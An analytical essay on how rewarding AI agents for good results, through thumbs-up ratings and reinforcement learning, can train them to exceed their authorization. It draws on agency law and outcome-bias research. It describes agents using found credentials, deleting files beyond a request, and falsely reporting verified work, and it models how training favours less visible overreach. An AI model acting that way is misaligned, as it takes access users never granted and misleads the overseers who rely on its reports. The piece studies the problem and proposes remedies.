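# How After-the-Fact User Approval Can Teach AI Agents to Overreach

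## How approval given afterwards becomes a training signal

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, to complete a task for a user. Some companies train their models on the reactions users give after the work is finished, such as a thumbs-up. A user who judges mainly by the result may reward an agent for a success it reached by exceeding its permission, and training on that reward may make the agent exceed its permission more often.

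In a constructed example, a user asks an agent to get a failed nightly report running. The agent reads the error log and finds that the job cannot reach its data. The agent's own account cannot reach it either. While searching the machine, the agent finds a stored administrator login that opens the whole database. It uses the login without asking, reruns the job and delivers the report. The user clicks thumbs-up. The agent could have stayed within its permissions by asking the user for access and waiting, perhaps until the next morning.

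OpenAI describes a similar case in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-5.6 Sol. An object-tracking job on a remote machine could not read its cloud files, so the model searched hidden credential caches, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the remote machine, and relaunched the job. The user had asked it to keep the pipeline running but had not authorized it to find credentials and move them between machines. OpenAI does not report how the user reacted, so the case illustrates the unauthorized act but not whether it was rewarded.

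### Being able to act and being allowed to

An episode is one complete run of an agent on a task, from the request to the final report. The authorization scope is what the user has permitted the agent to do, explicitly or by clear implication, at the time it acts. Any action outside that scope is overreach, even if it causes no harm. If the task is to repair the nightly report job, the scope includes reading the error log, because the agent has to find out why the job failed, but it doesn't include logging in as the administrator.

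The successful login shows only what the agent could do. Software permissions cover accounts and functions, but a user authorizes a task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a proposal for task-level permissions, gives the example of a bank transfer. An ordinary access scope can let an agent call the transfer function, but it cannot specify that the user wants to send $100 to Bob.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) formalizes this distinction by defining T as the set of all executions that the agent's environment makes possible, and C(c) as the subset that meets the requirements of context c. The nightly-report episode lies in T but outside C(c). If the user had written "use the admin login if you need it", the context would be different and the same keystrokes would meet its requirements. The delivered report would be the same, so a reward computed from it alone does not depend on whether the agent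 had permission.

An agent can overreach without causing harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, begin with a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. Emily checks and finds that the deleted messages were only promotions. She lost nothing important, but the agent still did more than she asked. An agent can also overreach by looking at something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task included no call, from data overreach, such as reading a user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. The nightly-report agent commits data overreach when it opens the stored credential and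 action overreach when it logs in.

What a user has authorized is often debatable, because users rarely spell out the scope of a request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) counts an action as authorized if the request permits it "explicitly or implicitly", and its cleanup example depends on what the request implicitly permits. A user casually asks for a cleanup of a directory that holds trash, project files and a backup with the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything. The automatic success check still passed, because the trash was gone.

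OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, requires a scope that user and model both understand, covering which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause for approval. Even if an out-of-scope action seems to be in the user's interest, the model should notify the user and seek approval. OpenAI also acknowledges that confirming every step would often be impractical, and that requests over trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming everything. Under these rules the nightly-report agent should have asked. The instruction to "get it running" gives some support for restoring access the job used to have, but much less for using an administrator's login that opens the whole database.

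Overreach of this kind differs from sabotage because the agent is pursuing the user's own goals. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) defines overeagerness as surprising, sometimes reckless action in pursuit of those goals, beyond what a reasonable user would expect. In one of the paper's test scenarios, an agent must publish code, but its own credential fails and a named colleague's valid credential sits in a nearby file. If the agent publishes the code with the colleague's credential, the result can please the user even though the agent should not have used it.

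### From a reaction to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly tries tasks, and a person or program gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely and the behaviour in low-scoring attempts less likely. It uses only the score, so the reasons behind a score don't affect training unless someone has built them into it.

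User reactions can supply that number. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. The company serves a version of the model to users, converts their responses into reward signals, retrains the model, and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Developers can also use people's judgments less directly, by training a second model, called a reward model, on records of those judgments to predict how a person would score a new episode.

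Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, distinguish outcome-based feedback, which scores the final result, from process-based feedback, which scores the individual steps. For the nightly report, outcome-based feedback would depend only on whether a correct report arrived, and one did. Process-based feedback would score reading the log well and using the credential badly. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) classifies preferences between whole episodes as outcome-based feedback. A user who picks the better of two finished runs has not marked any individual step.

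A score for the result nevertheless reaches every step, and a common training method shows how. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and the program compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt receives a value called its advantage:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

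Suppose an agent attempts the nightly report four times. Twice it uses the credential, delivers the report and earns a reward of 1. Twice it asks for access, stops there and earns 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the credential episodes get an advantage of +1 and the asking episodes get −1. GRPO then applies the same advantage to all turns of an episode, as *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Reading the log, opening the credential file and sending the report all become more likely together, and the request for access becomes less likely. (A real user sees only one attempt, so a company using this method on user reactions would need a reward model to score the others. The 0 for asking is also an assumption, and a good deal hangs on it.)

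In long episodes, the final score is also a poor measure of any single step. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of one failed tool call among hundreds, which barely affects the final reward. To address this, the company added feedback at the exact point where the model could have done better.

Scoring each step does not always solve the problem, because the result depends on how the scores are combined. In the process-based version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the advantage at each point is the sum of the normalized scores for the current step and all later ones. If using the credential scores −1, rerunning the job +1 and delivering the report +1, the credential step has an advantage of +1, so training still strengthens it. Uesato and colleagues tested a method that avoids this by treating each step as a separate episode. The model proposes many candidate next steps, and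 the program keeps the one with the highest score. With this method, requesting access would score higher than using the credential, provided that the people behind the scores disapprove of using it. They may not, because, as Uesato and colleagues note, a person who rates intermediate steps can simply defer to the outcome.

Conversely, a single score for a whole episode can reflect the process. A user who withholds the thumbs-up because of the credential is judging the process with one score. Shen applies the same idea with a formula that subtracts a fixed penalty from the final reward whenever the record of the episode contains a violation. If the penalty is larger than what the violation gains, the highest reward can go to safe completion, an episode that finishes the task with no overreach at any point.

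In some fields, feedback on outcomes indirectly discourages wrong steps too. Uesato and colleagues studied school mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. They expected feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps to diverge more in domains where undesirable behaviour helps to produce a highly rated outcome. Using the administrator's login is an example, because there would have been no report that night without it.

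### Four situations behind one thumbs-up

Suppose the agent's final message states that it logged in with the administrator's credential. One user reads this, considers it fine and clicks thumbs-up. This user has ratified the login, which means approving an act afterwards that they had not authorized when the agent did it. The term comes from the law of agency, which attaches conditions to ratification. A second user reads the same message and would rather the agent had asked, but overlooks the overreach and clicks thumbs-up for the report, because it is due and looks right.

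A third user gets a message that the report is running again, never opens the log, and does not know about the credential. The agent misleads a fourth user by falsely claiming that it restored the job's usual access.

Only the user who knew about the act and approved it has ratified it in the full sense. But if the reward is the thumbs-up, all four episodes earn the same amount. Even true ratification has a narrower scope than training. One user may be happy for an agent to use one login on one database, but the retrained model also serves people who have approved nothing of the kind.

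In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed mathematically what happens when people judge episodes that they see only in part. In their model, a person compares two episodes by how valuable they seem, given what the person saw and believes happened. Standard training on such comparisons then favours whatever looks best to the person, which may differ from what is best. They call the amount by which an episode's apparent value exceeds its true value the overestimation error. If the third user values the nightly-report episode at 1, believing that the agent used ordinary access, but would value it at −1 after learning about the credential, the overestimation error is 2, and training uses the apparent value of 1. In their own example, an agent installs software and hides the error messages when the installation fails. If the user takes the lack of error messages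 as a good sign, training rewards the agent for hiding them.

The analysis fits uninformed users better than users the agent misled. Lang and colleagues assume that what a person observes depends only on the state of the environment, and they leave out agents that directly tell people how their actions turned out. But agents do make such reports, and some are false. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not.

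It is hard to say how often users don't know what the agent did, but many look mainly at the end product. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 52.3% of survey respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 30.8% said they review changes step by step. The survey also found that 42.1% sometimes reduce or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. These figures are self-reported, and people who check the result may also check how the agent got it. A fuller and more honest final message would help users who did not know what the agent did or whom it misled, but it would do nothing about the user who read about the credential and approved anyway.

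### The chain of claims

For approval given afterwards to teach agents to overreach, four things must be true together:

1. Agents sometimes overreach. Training by trial can strengthen only what a model at some point tries, so there has to be some overreach to begin with.
2. Good results win approval for it. More exactly, an episode with overreach and a good result must score better than the permitted alternative.
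3. The approval enters training, directly or through a reward model.
4. Training on it makes overreach more frequent, in spite of whatever else in the training discourages it.

The second claim compares using the credential with asking for access. If the user grants access the next morning and the agent then delivers the report, that episode may earn its own thumbs-up, in which case training would not favor using the credential over asking. Some evidence suggests that asking goes unrewarded, though it comes from chat models, not agents. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, reports that users often don't give a thumbs-up to early clarifying responses and react instead to final, concrete answers.

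The same work complicates the third claim. Its developers found that models of user reactions were too open to reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways the designers did not intend, to serve directly as the target of reinforcement learning. They used the models instead to provide additional scores for ranking candidate responses. A company can thus collect many thumbs-ups but give them only a limited role in training.

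Each claim needs its own evidence. If tests of deployed agents found frequent overreach, that would support the first claim but would not show whether user approval was the cause. An automatic check that the nightly report had run would reward an agent for using the administrator's login just as a satisfied user would.

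## When rewarding results favours unauthorized means

### The legal conditions for ratification

Courts dealt with agents who exceed their authority long before AI agents existed. The law of agency covers people who act for others, such as employees, brokers and lawyers, and it calls the person they act for the principal. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act, based on what the principal has conveyed. The agent also has a duty to stay within that authority, and a good result afterwards does not supply authority the agent lacked when acting.

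The principal can still adopt the act afterwards. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, quotes the Restatement's definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had held actual authority. The person who acted must have been an agent or have claimed to be one. A principal who ratifies an act without knowing the material facts is not bound, unless the principal knew that facts were missing and went ahead anyway. For example, a principal who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and approves the agent's purchase of it without an inspection bears the risk that it needs expensive rewiring.

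In *Kristensen*, a marketing company called Click Media hired a firm to find customers for payday lenders, and the firm sent unlawful text advertisements. A recipient argued that Click Media and the lenders had ratified the texts by accepting the benefits without investigating. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Click Media knew that its contractor might send texts, but texting is a common way to advertise, and nothing Click Media knew would have led a reasonable person to investigate. By the same standard, the user who keeps the nightly report and has no idea that the agent logged in as the administrator has not ratified that login.

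The same court, the Ninth Circuit, reached the opposite result in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019). Debt collectors had repeatedly phoned a borrower on a number she had never given them, and she sued the company that owned her loans. The majority held that a jury could find ratification because the company kept accepting loan payments and stayed silent, although its own audits had found improper calls. Even if the company did not know exactly what the collectors were doing, it may have known enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, which the court calls willful ignorance. Judge Bybee dissented, writing that the company had reported the problems it found and asked for corrections, and that the majority's theory came close to holding it liable regardless of what it did. The dispute matters for users of AI agents, because someone who has read that agents go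 looking for credentials but never opens a log resembles the loan owner more than Click Media.

Approval must also be specific. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that open-ended consent is ineffective and that ambiguity about what was approved counts against ratification. In one case DeMott describes, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and absconded with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a state fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer on the other side argued that the client had ratified the settlement by accepting the fund's money, but the court found that this did not clearly follow. Accepting a benefit can be evidence of consent, but a person may have a claim to it for other reasons.

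Repeated approval can create authority for future acts. *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937), an Arkansas Supreme Court case, holds that a principal's acquiescence in a series of acts indicates authorization "to perform similar acts in the future". An Iowa case, *Fort Dodge Creamery v. Com. State Bank*, repeats the rule almost word for word. Whether the principal knew of the earlier acts is also relevant, according to a Restatement comment that DeMott quotes. So a user who reads on five consecutive mornings that the agent used the administrator's login for the nightly report, and never objects, has arguably authorized a sixth use. A user who gave five thumbs-ups without knowing about the login has not authorized its use, and even the informed user has said nothing about other databases.

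These rules do not transfer directly to software. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to computer science for ways to do both. Used that way, the law provides a standard to compare with a user's thumbs-up.

### One approval, every user

Unlike a legal ratification, which binds one principal to one act, training on a thumbs-up changes the model for everyone. The thumbs-up also doesn't specify what the user approves of, so it covers the report, the speed, the polite summary and the login alike.

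Principals in agency law also sometimes want the result without the means. DeMott reports that most legal systems do not let a principal keep the attractive parts of a deal and disown the rest at the other party's expense. A principal who ratifies a contract also takes on liability for any misrepresentations the agent used to get it. The principal has more freedom in dealing with the agent. French and Belgian law let a principal ratify while expressly reserving claims against the agent, and in the United States, a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss does not release the agent by doing so. A user who thinks "I'll use the report, but don't do that again" is making a similar reservation, which a thumbs-up button cannot record.

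Mistaken approval is also easier to undo in law than in training. Under California Civil Code § 2314, a principal may rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. A user who finds the login in the log a month later can perhaps withdraw the thumbs-up, but by then the company has trained the model on it, and the effect remains until further training changes it.

DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option, because the principal decides with hindsight and can accept the bargains that turned out well and reject the others. A human agent who oversteps therefore bears the risk that the principal will reject the result. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the overspend lies beyond the agent's authority, the agent has to pay the $50. Human agents know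 they can face financial and even criminal penalties, but software agents face neither. In training, a software agent's only penalty for overspending is any reduction in the user's rating.

### What later approval can legitimately teach

Agents should learn something from approval given afterwards, because instructions are always incomplete. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that under the common law, an agent is expected to interpret the principal's words, reasonably infer what the principal wants, and sometimes ask for clarification. But each clarification takes the principal's time, and with enough of them there is little point in delegating. An agent that disregarded every past reaction would ask about the same login every night. DeMott notes that one practical use of ratification is to settle how far an agent's authority reached when that was unclear, and adds that many agents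 who overstep are simply mistaken.

How much an approval reveals depends on what the user knew. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that a user would or would not permit the login. Users who would permit it click thumbs-up 95% of the time. Users who would object click thumbs-up 20% of the time if they have read about the login. After a thumbs-up from an informed user, the probability that the user permits such logins rises from 50% to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.1), or about 83%. If the user did not know about the login, both kinds of user click thumbs-up 95% of the time, and the probability stays at 50%. This is a statistical counterpart to the legal rule about material facts, because approval from a user who did not know about an act is no evidence that the user permits it.

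Informed approval can even justify changing an agent's behaviour for all users. If practically all users who know that an agent read the error log are content with it, then a request to fix the job implies permission to read the log, and a model that learns this has learned more accurately what it is authorized to do. When most informed users approve but a sizeable minority would object strongly, a remembered permission for one kind of act would record one user's approval without applying it to others. Kolt mentions proposals to train agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more readily. Such an agent would need informed reactions from users to learn when it can stop asking.

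The objection to training on approval therefore has to be limited to cases where the rating mixes approval of the result with approval of the means in a way that favours the unauthorized route. The broader objection, that approval comes too late to count, claims too much.

### The incentive in numbers

The following figures are an illustration, and no one has measured them. An agent can either overreach or ask first. Overreach succeeds with probability 0.9 and then earns a rating of +1. Otherwise it fails and earns −3, because a failed job with an unauthorized login in it makes users angry. The average rating is

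0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6

Asking first gets an average rating of 0.5. It never causes a disaster, but the user has to answer, and the job finishes later or sometimes not at all. Training on these ratings favours overreach, even though users punish a failure three times as heavily as they reward a success.

If users notice the breach in a fraction d of the successful episodes and deduct 0.3 when they do, the average for overreach falls to 0.6 − 0.27d, where 0.27 is the 0.9 chance of success times the deduction. Asking has the higher average only if d is greater than 0.1 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.37. That means more than a third of users who receive a working report would have to notice the breach and deduct for it.

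The threshold depends heavily on how much users deduct for a breach they notice. If a noticed breach cancels the approval (a deduction of 1), asking scores higher once users notice about 11% of breaches. If they deduct only 0.1, asking scores lower even when users notice every breach. Experiments showing that people judge a decision more kindly when it turned out well are relevant to which deduction is more realistic.

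It also depends on the agent's skill. The table fixes the value for asking at 0.5 and the deduction at 0.3, and varies how often overreach succeeds.

| Overreach succeeds | Average rating if no one notices | Average rating if everyone notices | Noticing rate above which asking wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.40 | 0.15 | asking always wins |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 37% |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.52 | overreach always wins |
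| 99% | 0.96 | 0.66 | overreach always wins |

An agent learns to ask first if it botches its unauthorized steps one time in seven, but not if it botches them only one time in twenty. A more skilled agent would probably also do better after asking, which would narrow this difference. Still, a clumsy agent in this model holds back partly because its overreach tends to go wrong where the user can see it, and that restraint weakens as agents improve.

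So far the ratings have covered all the consequences. Suppose each overreaching episode also carries a 5% chance of later harm that reduces its value by 10 on the same scale, such as the copied credential leaking or an auditor finding the login months afterwards. The expected harm is 0.5, so the true value of overreach, before any deduction for the breach itself, is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Asking is worth five times as much if it carries no such risk, but overreach still gets the better rating because the user gave it before the harm appeared.

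*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that this gap is typical of agents at work. Users and product teams feel friction at once, whereas the damage from a deleted record or a submitted regulatory form unfolds over time, involves several parties and is hard to trace to the action that caused it. People often blame it on an odd malfunction. The paper questions whether better measurement alone can close the gap. In the illustration, though, if companies could trace just over a fifth of the later harms to the episodes responsible and correct the ratings, asking would score higher than acting without authorization, even if no user noticed a breach.

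### How the score reaches the login

The training program works with batches of episodes, not an average over many ratings. GRPO, for example, compares several attempts at the same task within a batch. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts. It overreaches in four and succeeds in all of them, then complies in the other four and succeeds in two. Each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0, whether or not the agent overreached.

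Six of the eight attempts succeeded, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.43, or about +0.58, and each failure gets about −1.73. All four overreaching attempts succeeded, so their average advantage is about +0.58. Two of the four compliant attempts failed, so their average is (0.58 + 0.58 − 1.73 − 1.73) ÷ 4, or about −0.58.

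The two compliant successes get the same +0.58 as the overreaching ones, so the whole difference between the averages comes from the two compliant failures. If three of the four compliant attempts had succeeded, the averages would be +0.38 for overreaching attempts and −0.38 for compliant ones. If all four had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the batch would teach the model nothing about permissions. The pressure toward overreach therefore grows with how much less an agent can get done when it stays within its scope.

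Dividing by the standard deviation can make a mild but consistent preference affect training as much as a strong one. In the earlier batch of four attempts, suppose users rate the two that finished with the credential 1 and the two that stopped to ask 0.9. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if asking had been rated 0. In real data, noise from other differences between attempts would dilute this effect.

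Companies that train a reward model instead usually start from preference data, records of which of two episodes a person judged better. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring episode A to episode B depends only on the difference between their scores:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

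Suppose the agent used the login and delivered the report in episode A, stopped to ask in episode B, and 70% of raters prefer A. To fit these choices, the reward model learns to score A higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. It learns this even though no one labelled unauthorized logins as good, and some of the 70% may not have known there was one.

The 30% of raters who preferred the question affect only the size of the gap. How often the trained agent asks also depends on how hard the company trains it against the reward model. In a common setup, a penalty keeps the new model close to its starting behaviour, and the best policy multiplies the original odds of choosing A over B by e^(gap ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If an agent at first chooses each course equally often, training with β = 1 leaves it overreaching in 70% of episodes, which matches the split among raters.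 With β = 0.2, it overreaches in about 99% of episodes and almost never asks, even though 30% of raters preferred that it did.

The same 70% can also arise when most raters would object to the login if they knew about it. Suppose 80% of raters who miss the login prefer the finished episode, but 40% of those who see it do. If a quarter of raters see it, the overall share is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. The reward model learns the same gap of 0.85, although 60% of the raters who saw the login preferred the episode in which the agent asked.

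### How the effect could feed on itself

Users leave most episodes unrated, so a company has to decide how to count missing ratings. Suppose it records a complaint as −1 and everything else as +1. In 100 successful episodes where the agent overreached, 20 users notice and 5 of them complain. The company records 95 approvals and an average of 0.9, but the average among the 20 who noticed is 0.5. DeMott writes that, in law, a principal who merely stays silent has not consented, even if the principal knows all the material facts. Silence counts as consent when, for instance, past dealings give the principal reason to know that others will take it that way. A user who closes a window has seldom been warned that the company will treat this as approval. Interpreting silence may even discourage the agent from asking questions, because the company may infer satisfaction when a user leaves after a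 finished job but log an abandoned task when a user leaves after a question.

Training also makes the problem worse by favouring breaches that users don't notice. In the earlier illustration, a successful overreach earns 1 if the user misses it and 0.7 if the user notices, so training favours less visible ways of overreaching and final messages that leave out the login. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the agent planning to deceive. The fraction d falls as a by-product, which weakens the one thing that made asking competitive. Lang and colleagues' result that training on partly seen episodes favours what looks best applies here, and an honest message also lowers the agent's reward by 0.3. Human agents are under the opposite pressure. As Kolt explains, they must tell the principal the facts that matter to their duties, and they have to show that the disclosure was sufficient.

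Users who have watched an agent overstep nine times without trouble may also stop checking. If the share of users who notice overreach drops from 50% to 30%, its average rating rises from about 0.47 to 0.52, above the 0.5 for asking, and training that used to discourage overreach begins to encourage it. The agent then oversteps more often, and users become more used to it.

This last loop is less clearly harmful than it looks. Under the rule about series of acts, a user who knows about the logins and has stopped objecting may have widened the agent's authority, so the agent is no longer overreaching for that user. But a user who isn't paying attention can give the same ratings without widening the agent's authority, and the company can't tell the two cases apart from the ratings alone.

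Finally, each retrained model produces the episodes for the next round. If the agent rarely asks for permission, raters see few episodes in which it does, so the preference data can no longer correct its failure to ask. When all eight attempts in a GRPO batch overreach, there is no compliant attempt to compare them with. If all eight succeed, their advantages are zero and training doesn't reduce the overreaching. If some fail, training favours the successful attempts over the failed ones, which makes the agent better at overreaching.

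### Assumptions that reverse the result

These results depend on the assumed numbers, and the 0.5 for asking is the most doubtful. If the agent asks a short, well-timed question, the user answers within a minute, and the job then runs, asking might average 0.7. That would beat the 0.6 for overreach even if no user ever noticed a breach. In the batch of eight, the pressure to overreach also disappears once compliant attempts succeed as often as the others. A company can create these conditions without changing the ratings, by making permission quick to give and ensuring that a person or simulated user answers the agent's requests during training.

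Another approach is to remove the agent's access to unauthorized means. Desai and Riedl prefer not to manage AI agents through incentives and penalties, as the law does with people, and instead rely partly on APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or services from another. If an agent cannot read a stored administrator login, training can never reward it for using that login. This works when a technical permission can separate the breach from authorized use. It works less well for an agent that deletes emails when the user asked only for suggestions, because the same account may need permission to delete on other days.

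A company can also penalize the breach itself. Shen works out how large the penalty has to be, and *RLVP* (2026) tests such penalties in training. In the batch of eight, taking more than 0.5 off each overreaching attempt would make those attempts average less than the others. But a program or a person has to detect the breach first.

Users could make the deduction themselves if they cared enough. Suppose a noticed breach turns a rating of +1 into −1. Overreach then averages 0.6 − 1.8d, and asking scores higher once users notice about 6% of breaches. One widely reported incident might be enough to shift reactions that far. But the training program would be no better at distinguishing permitted steps from breaches. If angry users also mark down steps that they had permitted, or that any reasonable reading of the request would include, the model learns to avoid those too. The agent with the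 failed nightly report may then ask permission to read the error log.

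## Experiments on how results affect people's approval

In the illustration with invented ratings, overreach was rewarded because users who received a working report deducted little or nothing for the login used to produce it. Psychologists have documented a related tendency, called outcome bias, to judge the same decision more kindly when it turns out well, even if the person deciding could not have known the result.

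### One decision, two results

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. Most of the cases came in pairs that differed only in whether the treatment worked. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

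The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all seven pairs of cases, successes scored 0.70 higher than failures. The students saw both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. In other experiments in the same paper, a good outcome also made people more willing to let the decision maker decide for them.

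Baron and Hershey stated the odds in each case because someone who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can often reasonably treat a good result as some evidence of a good decision. Users of AI agents usually don't know what the agent knew. When the nightly report arrives, the user can fairly infer that the agent diagnosed the fault correctly, but not that it was allowed to use the administrator's login.

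One explanation Baron and Hershey offer is that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A death on the operating table makes the risk of surgery stand out. If people judge agents the same way, the administrator's login would stand out to them after a leak, but they would hardly notice it after a night without problems.

The original sample was very small, but the effect has replicated well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each participant saw only one version, much as a user sees only one episode. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did, both large effects for psychology.

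The comparison between physician and patient is relevant to agents because the physician decides for someone else. When the operation succeeded, participants rated the physician's decision and the patient's own decision almost identically (1.81 and 1.76). When it failed, they rated the physician's decision at 0.45 and the patient's at 0.90. So participants marked the physician down for deciding on someone else's behalf only when the operation failed. However, the case does not suggest that the physician lacked consent, so the comparison offers only tentative evidence about permission.

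Asking raters to ignore the result may not help much. In the replication, the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count still rated successes 0.75 higher. Most of the others thought it should count, so they would probably not accept that this was an error.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, contains a stricter version of the test. The operation that failed was the safer one, with a death rate of 2%, compared with 8% for the one that succeeded. Participants still rated the decision higher after the success (1.66) than after the failure (0.88).

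No one in these medical cases disregards an instruction. Research on investment comes closer to that situation. Aiyer and colleagues point to evidence that outcomes affect people's trust in financial agents even when chance decides the outcomes. In one such experiment, an agent invested a client's money, and the client could see exactly how much the agent had put at risk. The client then chose a reward for the agent of up to 100 points. Clients who knew the outcome gave about 29 points after good luck and 11 after bad luck, while clients who chose before learning the outcome gave about 19. Good luck therefore raised the reward and bad luck lowered it. Aiyer and colleagues could not separate these two effects because all their participants learned an outcome.

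In another experiment, clients first told an adviser how boldly to invest, choosing from labels such as "balanced" and "aggressive growth". After an unlucky draw, they were more satisfied with advisers who had followed the request than with those who had not. After a lucky draw, the difference was not statistically significant. Clients were also more satisfied with advisers who departed from the request and got lucky than with advisers who followed it and lost.

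That last result bears directly on the claim that overreach with a good result can score better than the permitted alternative, but it has some weaknesses as evidence about AI agents. The labels were vague, clients had to work out for themselves whether the adviser had complied, and some of the departures may have been more cautious than the request. An adviser who obeys and loses money also harms the client more than an agent that asks for access and waits until morning.

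### Credit for the user's own good choices

People may also credit an AI system with a success they produced themselves. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two experiments in which people searched possibly dangerous buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. The gear neutralized every threat, and anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation, but participants had an incentive to finish quickly. The robot's sensor readings followed a fixed script, so two people working with the same version of the robot could get different results only by making different choices about when to follow its advice.

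Participants then rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on 7-point scales. The benevolence scale included statements such as "The robot looks out for what is important to me". Gurney and colleagues controlled for the version of the robot and how often each person followed its advice. Among 199 people in the first experiment, who made 24 choices each, each additional correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating 0.126 points higher, or about 0.6 points for five more correct choices. Among 159 people in the second experiment, who made 45 choices each, the rating was 0.100 points higher per correct choice.

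The results were weaker for the other two traits. Integrity ratings rose with correct choices in the first experiment but not in the second. For ability, the first experiment had only 78 complete responses and showed no clear effect, and the second gave weak support for one.

It is surprising that ratings of benevolence were affected most, since a participant's own lucky or careful choices are not evidence of whether the robot means well. But the analysis is correlational, and attentive people might both choose better and rate more generously. The robot also only gave advice and had no permissions it could exceed. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a user pleased with a report would think well of the agent's conduct in general, including conduct the user never examined.

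People hold an AI system responsible for the methods it chooses when the consequences are bad. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money. The system did so by hacking bank accounts, which caused financial losses. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and rated it better able to foresee the outcome (an average of 67.9, against 38.1 for the user). Every participant read about the same losses, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged hacking that caused none.

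### When people decide before the agent acts

If the agent asks before acting, the result cannot influence the user's answer. The user still has to pay attention, and experiments suggest that attention depends heavily on how the agent asks.

In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let 8 routine actions through and referred the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask, or could never act.

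People who decided case by case let 40% of the overreach through, compared with 46% when a model screened the actions and 60% when people wrote their own rules. The difference between writing rules and deciding case by case remained reliable after statistical correction, but the difference between writing rules and model screening did not. Rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and they usually said yes.

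| Action outside the task | Approved, deciding case by case | Approved, with model screening | Approved when own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
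| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

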